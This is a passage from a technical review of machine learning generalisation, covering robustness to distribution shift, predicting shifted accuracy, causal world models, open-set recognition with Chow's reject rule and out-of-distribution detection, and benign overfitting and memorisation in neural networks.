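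That result contradicts Miller and colleagues less than it seems to. Among models whose accuracy differs by a point or two, even a tight relationship produces a weak correlation, because small deviations from the line are as large as the differences between the models. Miller and colleagues compared models across a far wider range of accuracy. Both findings may well hold, in which case in-distribution accuracy separates weak models from strong ones but is a poor way to choose between strong ones.

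### Effective robustness and broader training data

If shifted accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, high shifted accuracy alone does not show that a model is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same in-distribution accuracy. On the trend line from the ImageNet retest, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy should reach 68.6% on the new images. If it reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

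A training method can improve a model's score on this measure while lowering its accuracy on the new images. Suppose a method reduces a standard model's in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 70%. At 70%, the line predicts 57.5% accuracy on the new images, but the model reaches 60%. Its effective robustness is therefore 2.5 points, even though its accuracy on the new images is 8.6 points lower than the standard model's. Relative robustness, a second measure in the same paper, is this direct effect of a method on shifted accuracy. None of the 204 models in the paper's comparison had both high effective robustness and high relative robustness.

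One obvious way to rise above the line is to train on broader data. Miller and colleagues tested this with networks pretrained on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than the datasets they were then trained on. For wildlife photographs, these networks followed a clearly different line from networks trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, they stayed on the same line, so the broader data raised both accuracies without adding effective robustness. For the tissue images, pretraining did not make shifted accuracy more predictable. Broader data seems to help with some changes and not others, and to help, it plausibly must contain the variation found in the new source.

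The same consideration applies to models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web. A sketch of a dog is novel to a network trained only on photographs, but perhaps not to one whose training data included sketches. High accuracy on sketches may then show only that they were less novel to the second network.

### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

Someone about to use a classifier in a new place often has plenty of inputs from there but no labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy in this situation, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. One method finds the confidence level that a classifier exceeds on a share of old cases equal to its accuracy on them, then takes the share of new cases above that level as its predicted accuracy. Another uses how often different models agree. Yu and colleagues scored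 each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies, which is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly and around 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

| Test data | What changed | Average rank correlation | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.746 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.705 | 9 of 10 |
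| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated collection | 0.565 | 5 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.185 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds shown on land | 0.059 | 1 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | −0.248 | 1 of 10 |

(The averages understate some successes, because one method usually gave a strong correlation of the wrong sign. Without it, the average for CIFAR-10-C is 0.92.)

Prediction works for NICO++ but fails for Waterbirds, although both involve new backgrounds. Yu and colleagues describe the shift in NICO++ as mostly a covariate shift, whereas in the Waterbirds training data the background is a spurious feature that correlates with the type of bird. They suspect that prediction fails in such cases because classifiers are overconfident. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most of the blond people were women, and classifiers confidently labelled blond men as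 not blond. When Yu and colleagues divided another collection into groups without such a correlation, the average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

In the cow example, a classifier that has learned how often the background indicates the correct label would be 95% confident about every photograph from either source. Any accuracy estimate based on its confidence would be about 95%, but its actual accuracy on the new source is 10%. Comparing it with other classifiers that also rely on the background wouldn't help, because they would all agree. These methods work best when new conditions lower a classifier's confidence, which doesn't happen when it relies on a spurious feature.

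Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to avoid this by looking inside the network. They define a circuit as the small set of units and connections that a network uses to recognise a particular class, and they extract one circuit per class from each of several training sources. Their score is the average similarity of circuits for the same class across sources, minus the average similarity of circuits for different classes. A network scores highly if it uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and in cartoons, and a different circuit for horses.

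They trained 48 models, combining four network designs, four training objectives and three ways of limiting overfitting. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The score's rank correlation with shifted accuracy was 0.88 on PACS, and 0.82 and 0.79 on two larger collections. On PACS, the correlation was 0.73 for in-distribution accuracy and only 0.15 for an estimate of the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The weak result for the distance is what one would expect from the cow example, since the size of a shift is little help in predicting which classifiers it will hurt.

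The method needs no data from the new source, but it needs data from several old sources. With a single training source, the rank correlations fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that models with higher shifted accuracy have higher scores, which they checked on their 48 models but did not prove. Their theoretical case relies partly on the claim that two networks can compute the same function through different circuits. But two networks that compute the same function on every input have the same shifted accuracy, however much their circuits differ, so the argument works only for networks that agree on the old sources and differ on other inputs.

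### Is robustness to shift one property?

If robustness to shift were a single quality, a model that did unusually well under one change would tend to do so under others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one collection and tested it throughout training on seven other collections.

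Better models tend to score higher on every test set, which would make any two test sets look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each shifted accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy at the same point in training and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values, much as in calculating effective robustness. They then correlated these differences between pairs of test sets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. The correlations were not stronger in larger models.

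The accuracies themselves vary just as much. These are the results for the largest model of each family after training on 128 examples from a collection called SNLI, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
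| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did better on SciTail, and OLMo2 did better on HANS and PAWS, so neither model was more robust on all three. OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, although its MNLI results alone would have suggested that it handled new conditions well.

The correlations compare moments within the training of one model, so they show whether two accuracies rise and fall together, which isn't quite the same as whether a model that is robust to one change is robust to another. The study covers one task and no models above 32 billion parameters, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had already been trained on some of the test sets. Still, these results and those from the tissue images and bird photographs fit Freiesleben and Grote's view that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers.

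### Wide robustness and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a predictor able to handle every change in some wide class must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise. A causal model is a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike an ordinary joint distribution, it also determines what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable's value.

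The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment and then receives some utility. A classifier is a simple case, with utility 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The conditions are as follows:

- The decision does not affect the variables on which the utility depends. This holds for classification, but not for a robot whose actions change its surroundings.
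- The best decision rule differs between at least some possible environments. Otherwise the agent could ignore every shift.
- The agent does well under all "local interventions", which replace a variable's value v with some f(v), and under all random mixtures of them. Setting a variable to a constant and shifting an object in an image are examples.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable affects the outcome without ever affecting the average utility.

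If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions under all these interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its utility is always within δ of the best achievable, the reconstruction is approximate. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing.

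The proof uses the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose rain makes a road wet with probability 0.8, and an agent has to bet on whether the road is wet without seeing the rain or the road. An intervention makes it rain with probability q and otherwise dries the road. The road is then wet with probability 0.8q, so an agent that knows about the intervention switches its bet to "wet" when q passes 0.625, the point where 0.8q equals 0.5. An observer who knows only where the switch occurs can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the probability that rain makes the road wet. Repeating this with other interventions recovers the rest of the model.

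The agent in the theorem is told which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, so it too must have the causal knowledge. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. The theorem does not show that a separate model could be found stored inside the agent.

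Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions under such interventions. Wide robustness and causal knowledge are therefore nearly equivalent under these conditions. But the theorem requires robustness to a very wide class of changes. A digit reader that keeps its accuracy on five scanners does not meet the third condition, so the theorem cannot be used to infer what it has learned. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but less. Some shifts, such as a change in how people select cases for the data, also fall outside the theorem because they are hard to describe as interventions.

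The result implies that a learner trained on data from one source could predict new data from that source almost perfectly and still have no basis for knowing what to do when conditions change. Take a predictor that infers rain from a wet road. If someone hoses the road, wetness stops being a sign of rain. If wet roads caused rain, hosing the road would bring rain, and the prediction would still be good. A record of rainy days and wet roads fits both causal directions equally well, however long it is. Richens and Everitt note that further assumptions about the process, or data gathered after an intervention, can sometimes settle the direction.

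## Inputs of unknown kinds and the option to refuse

One of a classifier's possible answers is still correct when conditions change but the classes stay the same. If a digit reader is given a picture of an apple, however, all ten answers are wrong and the best response is to refuse. Refusing is one of the three ways to "tolerate" new information. Accuracy on new digits is not evidence that the reader can do this, because inputs that are all digits never test it.

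### Probabilities that add up to one

Most neural network classifiers compute a score zᵢ for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities always add up to 1, so a digit classifier divides all the probability among the ten digits, whatever the image shows.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a digit classifier gives a real 6 a score of 4 for "6" and −3 for every other digit, and gives an image of an apple −2 and −9. The apple's scores are all six points lower, which suggests a poor match with every digit. But the differences between scores are the same, so softmax gives both images a 99.2% probability of being a 6.

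In their 2020 review of robust pattern recognition, Zhang and colleagues describe a remedy that converts each score to a probability separately, using the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)), so the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The real 6 then gets 98% for "6" and the apple 12%. This helps only if the network gives the apple low scores, which training on digits does not ensure.

Another remedy is to add an eleventh class for inputs that aren't digits, but this requires examples of such inputs. Researchers have tried using as examples the meaningless patterns that networks confidently classify as digits. The review reports that they could still produce new patterns that fooled the network, even after many rounds of retraining.

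### Known and unknown

The review divides the inputs a classifier may meet into four kinds:

- **Known knowns** are new cases of the classes in the training data, such as another handwritten 4. The main danger with them is overfitting.
- **Known unknowns** are outliers far from the training data, such as the apple.
- **Unknown knowns** lie near the boundaries between classes, where people think the classifier's answers are reliable but they are not. Adversarial examples belong here.
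- **Unknown unknowns** come from several new classes, which the system should tell apart instead of marking them all as "unknown".

The line between known unknowns and unknown unknowns seems to depend less on the input than on what people want done with it. One letter A among the digits is an outlier, but if the office starts receiving thousands of alphabetic characters, it will probably want a class for each letter.

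### Refusing doubtful inputs

The oldest rule for refusing, due to C. K. Chow, compares the expected penalty for answering with the penalty for refusing. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a refusal. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better when p is below 0.9. A digit reader should therefore refuse an image that is a 1 with probability 70% and a 7 with probability 30%, because answering has an expected penalty of 0.3. If the probability of a 1 were 95%, the expected penalty would be 0.05, so the reader should answer. Chow showed that refusing below such a threshold is the best possible rule, provided the probabilities are correct.

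The softmax probabilities for the apple are not correct, because they cover only the known classes. The true probability that an image is a 6 is the probability that it shows a digit, times the probability of a 6 given that it shows a digit. Softmax gives only the second factor. If a fifth of the images with the apple's scores showed no digit, the true probability of a 6 would be 0.8 × 0.992 = 0.79, and the classifier would refuse under Chow's rule. But training data that contain only digits cannot be used to estimate this fraction. For this reason, Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, warn against making probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes when unknown classes exist.

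They also point out that the problem can get worse as inputs get further from the known classes. An example has two equally common classes whose inputs are single numbers, normally distributed with means −2 and +2 and standard deviation 1. It can be used to compare Chow's rule with a modified rule by Dubuisson and Masson, which refuses inputs where the overall density Σ pᵢ p(x|i) is low (pᵢ is the share of class i).

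| Input | Top probability | Density | Chow's rule, threshold 0.9 | Density rule, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halfway between the classes) | 50% | 0.054 | Refuse | Answer |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 99.97% | 0.200 | Answer | Answer |
| 6 (far from both classes) | Above 99.99% | 0.00007 | Answer | Refuse |

The input at 6 resembles nothing in the training data, but it is so much farther from −2 than from +2 that the top probability is almost 1. Chow's rule detects inputs that could belong to more than one known class, and the density rule detects unfamiliar inputs. Neither rule detects both kinds, so a system that may receive both needs both rules. The densities are given in this example, but for images someone would have to estimate them in hundreds of dimensions.

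### Open-space risk

Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Managing the unknown in machine learning*, describe the underlying problem as over-occupied space. An ordinary classifier divides the whole input space among the known classes, including vast regions with no training cases, so it always assigns an input from an unknown class to a known one.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2013. Draw a ball of radius r around each training case, and a much larger ball S that contains them all. The open space O is the part of S outside the small balls. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises a given class and 0 elsewhere, the open-space risk is

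R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the share of the class's territory that lies in open space.

Suppose S has an area of 100 and the small balls around the training 4s cover an area of 5. A classifier with a straight boundary labels half of S as "4", including those 5 units. Its open-space risk is 45/50 = 0.9. A classifier that labels only 6 units as "4", including the same 5, has a risk of 1/6, or about 0.17.

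The measure counts area and ignores how often inputs fall there, so despite its name it is not the probability of an error. Ignoring frequency is hard to avoid when nobody knows which unknown inputs will occur. The measure also depends on the chosen r.

The lookup table that labels only stored images has zero open-space risk, but it never recognises a new 4. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of open-space risk and a multiple of the training error. Bendale and Boult proved that if a classifier's scores fall with distance from the known data, some threshold on those scores reduces open-space risk to any desired level, including zero. They add that the classifier may generalise little or not at all at the zero-risk threshold.

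Their own method applies a learned transformation to the features, then accepts an input only if it lies within a distance τ of the average of some class. They tested it on ImageNet with 500 known categories and 500 unknown ones. It scored almost 74% higher than the same kind of classifier without the option to refuse, which gets every unknown image wrong. In a smaller test, refusing when the softmax probability was low did about as badly as never refusing. They chose τ partly by using some categories set aside as unknown, so the method relied on a little information about unfamiliar images.

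### Detecting, labelling and learning

After refusing an input, a system can also learn from it. Bendale and Boult call this open-world recognition and define it as a repeating cycle. The system detects and collects inputs of unknown classes, people label them, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. For example, if people label 200 of the digit reader's refused images as the letter A, "A" becomes the eleventh class and later As are known knowns.

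Zhang and colleagues discuss replacing the human labellers with clustering. A large group of similar refused images would count as a new class, and a small group as outliers. The difficulty is deciding how many classes the refused images contain.

In Bendale and Boult's method, adding a class only requires averaging the features of its examples, because each class has a separate model. Networks that learn all the boundaries between classes together are usually more accurate, but a new class shifts the existing boundaries, so people have to retrain the network on all the data.

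### Accuracy and detection

Better classifiers might also be better at detecting unknown classes. To test this, researchers usually measure detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a familiarity score, and AUROC is the probability that a random input of a known class scores higher than a random input of an unknown class, with ties counting half. If three known inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the known input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Calculating AUROC does not require choosing a score threshold, although anyone using the detector has to pick one.

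Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found strong support for this expectation. They trained networks on some classes of a collection, for example six of the ten digits, and used other classes as unknowns. Across the standard small collections, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC correlated at 0.95. Part of this correlation may arise because digits are easier than photographs for both tasks. But on ImageNet alone, with 1,000 other categories as unknowns, the correlation across network designs was still 0.88 when the unknown categories resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

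Their explanation is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its top probability always matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when its top probability is 70%. Standard training would produce a calibrated classifier with unlimited data, so more accurate networks should also be better calibrated. A low top probability should then be a better sign of an unknown class. This last step is weaker than the others, because calibration on known classes does not constrain the probabilities for an input from an unknown class, such as an apple.

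One transformer network detected unknown categories better than expected from its accuracy, but some of those categories were not new to it because its earlier training had included them.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, suspected that comparisons across network designs mix the effect of accuracy with those of size and design. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight collections of unknown inputs that ranged from categories similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

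AUROC, averaged over detectors and collections, rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the network trained with the original method (Spearman's rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, AUROC declined slightly and was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.082). Over all 56 networks, the correlation was 0.04.

The rising part is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the networks below the baseline had undergone adversarial training. This training lowers accuracy and shrinks the score differences that many detectors use, so it may explain why accuracy and detection fell together.

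Individual networks differ more than the correlations suggest. Calibration error in the table is the average difference between a network's predicted probability and its accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, largest changes | 54.6% | 13.3 points | 70.6% |
| AugMix (blends altered versions of one image) | 77.6% | 1.9 points | 89.7% |
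| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 20.4 points | 84.1% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 18.8 points | 79.7% |

CutMix produced the most accurate of these four networks, but its AUROC was ten points below AugMix's. The argument of Vaze and colleagues fails at calibration, since the more accurate network was not the better calibrated one. The adversarially trained network had the lowest AUROC of the four, so its robustness to small adversarial changes did not make it good at detecting unknown classes.

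Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to how methods such as MixUp and CutMix change a network's features. These methods squeeze the features into a smaller region, set more of them near zero and narrow the range of the top scores, so known and unknown inputs overlap more. Detectors that rely on the scores or on unusually strong features decline most, while those based on distances or on statistics of the features are fairly stable.

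They also checked whether detectors merely pick out images that are difficult for the network. The table gives AUROC for three detectors across the 56 networks. The first column of figures covers known classes only and shows how well each detector separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones.

| Detector | Correct vs misclassified | Correct vs unknown | Misclassified vs unknown |
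|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Distance to training images (KNN) | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Statistics of features at many layers (GRAM) | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The top probability is good at finding errors but often fails to distinguish misclassified images of known classes from images of unknown classes. GRAM finds errors no better than chance, but it separates images of unknown classes equally well from correctly classified and misclassified images of known classes. The top probability detects doubt, as Chow's rule does, while GRAM detects unfamiliarity, as the density rule does.

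No detector was best for every network. The combination of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately, and the kind of unknown input accounted for 34%. SCALE had the best average rank and did very well on the originally trained network, but its performance varied a lot across the others. Krumpl and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 in detail, though a preliminary check on vision transformers agreed with their main findings. These results are compatible with Vaze and colleagues' ResNet comparison, because the networks of different sizes in that comparison may well have improved at both tasks for a common reason. But a new training method that improves accuracy does not reliably improve detection.

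### When detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from known ones alone. They define a situation as a source of known inputs, a source of unknown inputs and the proportion in which the two occur. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error of any available classifier as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

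If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all available classifiers refuse the same inputs. This is because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose a classifier trained on 0s is given the letter O, written identically. If 10% of the inputs are Os, the best policy is to accept everything. If 90% are Os, the best policy is to refuse everything. The training data contain only 0s in both situations, so no algorithm can use them to choose the right policy each time.

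Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection still cannot be learned for all situations without overlap if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one available classifier marks it as unknown.
- The set of available classifiers has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility mentioned in connection with changed conditions.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs an available classifier can accept as known.

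A finite VC dimension, which networks of a fixed size usually have, is enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it is part of the obstacle to detecting inputs of unknown kinds. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digit images meet this condition, but the guarantee is of little use because an algorithm could satisfy it by accepting only images it has stored, which works only after it has seen nearly everything the source can produce.

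Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They showed that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown classes don't overlap, any classifier is available, and the amount of data required is allowed to vary by situation. However many training cases there are, the gaps between them could belong to an unknown class or to the known ones. The training cases alone therefore can't determine where the known classes end, which is another instance of the missing-premise problem.

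Garov and Chaudhuri also show which assumptions help. If every unknown input is more than a distance τ from everything the known source can produce, an algorithm can accept an input that lies within τ of some training case and refuse it otherwise. It then never accepts an unknown input, and with enough data it rarely refuses a known one, because nearly every known input has a training case within τ. If the known inputs also fit into a region of limited size, the same amount of data is enough for all such situations. Sufficiently smooth densities can replace the gap between known and unknown inputs.

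The amount of data needed can still be enormous, because the number of regions of width τ grows exponentially with the number of features, like the number of cells in Xu and Mannor's bound. The gap is plausible between apples and digits, but not between the letter O and the digit 0. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, which fits what Krumpl and colleagues found in practice.

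### The price of refusing

To refuse an input, a classifier needs only evidence that its available answers are unreliable, whereas a correct prediction requires knowing the input's class. Refusal can therefore prevent an error even when none of the available answers is correct. However, the user gets no answer, and somebody else has to deal with the input. A detector also refuses some inputs that the classifier would have got right. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe the problem as a balance in which boundaries must be tight enough to exclude unknown classes but loose enough to admit new examples of known ones.

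In Krumpl and colleagues' study, detectors applied to the originally trained network let through about 42% of unknown inputs on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of known ones. We can imagine a digit reader with the same rates that makes no errors on digits, where an error again carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of 0.1.

| Non-digits among 1,000 inputs | Digits refused | Non-digits refused | Non-digits accepted | Total cost | Cost without refusing |
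|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 58 | 42 | 52.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1 |

The option to refuse roughly halves the total loss when a tenth of the inputs are not digits. When only one in 1,000 is not a digit, nearly all the refusals are of ordinary digits, and the option makes the total loss more than five times as high. The loss is the same with or without the option when about 1% of the inputs are not digits, but training data that contain only digits do not show whether the true share is above or below that.

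## Fitting the training data exactly

Refusing some inputs does not make a classifier's remaining answers more accurate. The traditional way to improve accuracy is to avoid fitting the training data too closely, since a predictor that has learned accidental patterns in its training cases should make errors when those patterns change. Modern neural networks often fit their training data exactly, including wrong labels, and still predict new cases well. But an exact fit can make a predictor fragile under a distribution shift, as much because of wrong labels and nuisance features as because of the fit itself.

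### Bias and variance

The case against a tight fit starts by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the random part of the answer, which nobody can predict. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

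For example, suppose y equals x² plus noise with variance 1, and the training inputs are 0.1 apart. A program predicts y at x = 0 by averaging the y values of the k nearest training inputs.

| k | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 41 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 2.98 |

With k = 1, the program reproduces every training answer exactly, including the noise. With k = 41, the noise nearly cancels, but the average includes inputs up to 2 away, where x² is as high as 4. An intermediate k does best because it reduces the noise without averaging over inputs that are so far away.

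*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) traces the trade-off between bias and variance to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues and applies it to model size. Models with too few parameters have high bias and low variance, while those with too many have low bias and high variance. The usual advice was therefore to choose a model rich enough to express the structure in the data but too simple to fit spurious patterns. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook's warning that exact fits are unlikely to predict future data well.

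### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing the training labels with random ones. Nothing in such data can help a network label new photographs. The table shows results without the usual techniques against overfitting. All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

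| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Fitting the random labels took only a few times as long as fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n different inputs with d features each. For 50,000 photographs with 3,072 brightness values each, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

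These results rule out explanations of generalisation that depend only on the network design and the images. Randomising the labels changes neither, so any guarantee computed from those two alone gives the same limit on the generalisation gap for true and random labels. That limit must allow a gap of about 90 points after training on random labels, so it cannot explain a gap of 14 points after training on true ones. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to VC dimension and to uniform stability. It does not apply to Xu and Mannor's bound, because ε may be larger for a network trained on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the same conflict by noting that, if the networks were effectively choosing from a small set of simple rules, none of those rules should have fitted random labels.

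Techniques against overfitting do not resolve the puzzle. Random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised fairly well without them. The puzzle also arises outside deep networks. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves that linear models with more parameters than training cases can memorise any training data and still have a test error near zero on suitable problems.

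When Zhang and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily, eventually reaching the 90% expected from random guessing.

### Double descent

As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls and then rises, as the trade-off between bias and variance predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and beyond that size it can fall again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) combined both parts in a single "double descent" curve, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989.

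Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 training cases with noise of variance 1, and p independent features of variance 1. Only one feature affects the answer, with weight 1. Least squares gives a unique best fit when p is below 100, but when p is above 100, many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and we use the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit. The table gives the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise.

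| Features | From variance | From bias² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Near 100 features there is hardly any choice of fit, and reproducing the noise takes enormous weights. With 1,000 features, small weights are enough, but the fit spreads the signal's effect over all the features, and the signal feature gets only about a tenth of its correct weight. The predictor is then no better than always predicting 0, which has an excess error of 1. A falling error curve is therefore not evidence of a good predictor. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) recommends measuring bias and variance separately, because the total can fall while one of them rises. According to *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*,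 researchers have also questioned whether double descent is inherent to deep learning.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when the minimum-norm fit predicts almost as well as the best linear rule, despite fitting all the noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It requires a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and many more low-variance directions than training cases.

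To see why, we can change the example to 1,000 training cases, one signal feature with variance 1, and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001 each. The weak features have a total variance of only 10, which is small compared with the 1,000 training cases, so the signal feature keeps about 99% of its correct weight. The fit reproduces the noise by putting a tiny weight on each weak feature. The contributions from these features add up to the noise in each training case, but they mostly cancel on a new case, whose weak features are unrelated to those in the training data. The error they add there is about 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the noise variance.

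The general theorem uses the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the data along their main directions, and two ways of counting how many directions matter after the first k:

- r_k = Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ / λ_(k+1)
- R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ²

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k\*/n + n/R_k\*) to the expected error, where σ² is the noise variance. The fit also preserves the signal if r₀/n is small. In the example, r₀ is 11, k\* is 1 and R₁ is 100,000, so k\*/n, n/R_k\* and r₀/n are all about 1% or less.

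If the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, overfitting becomes harmless as n grows only when the kth largest variance shrinks almost exactly like 1/k. In a finite space with many more dimensions than training cases, a much wider range of variance patterns works. Most of this theory concerns the minimum-norm fit, partly because gradient descent started from zero finds it in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of measuring the size of the weights. It also shows that overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data and not for other data, or the reverse, so results for one kind of data don't automatically carry over to another.

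For many methods, fitting wrong labels is harmful. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, so it always fits its training data exactly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes it as eventually optimal under mild conditions, but these conditions must exclude label noise. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the nearest label is wrong 10% of the time, however much data there is. The same chapter advises against training networks until they fit noisy data. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled cases before mislabelled ones, so stopping training early can let them learn the signal without fitting much of the noise.

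### Memorising rare cases

Stopping early can also prevent a learner from reaching the lowest possible error. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that reaching it sometimes requires memorising labels. He measures memorisation of a training case as the probability that the learned classifier gives the case its training label, minus the same probability when the case is left out of the training data. For the memorising program from the first section, this difference is 90 percentage points. In expectation, the average difference over all training cases equals the generalisation gap.

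The argument is about kinds of case within a class, such as a particular species of bird photographed from below. A few kinds are common, but many are rare, so even a large training set contains many kinds exactly once. If nothing else in the data indicates the label of such a case, the learner can only get it right by memorising it. With n training examples, memorising is worthwhile if the kind makes up about 1/n of the source, because it will then come up again at a noticeable rate, but almost worthless if the kind is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare the kind is, so to benefit from the useful examples it has to memorise the useless ones as well.

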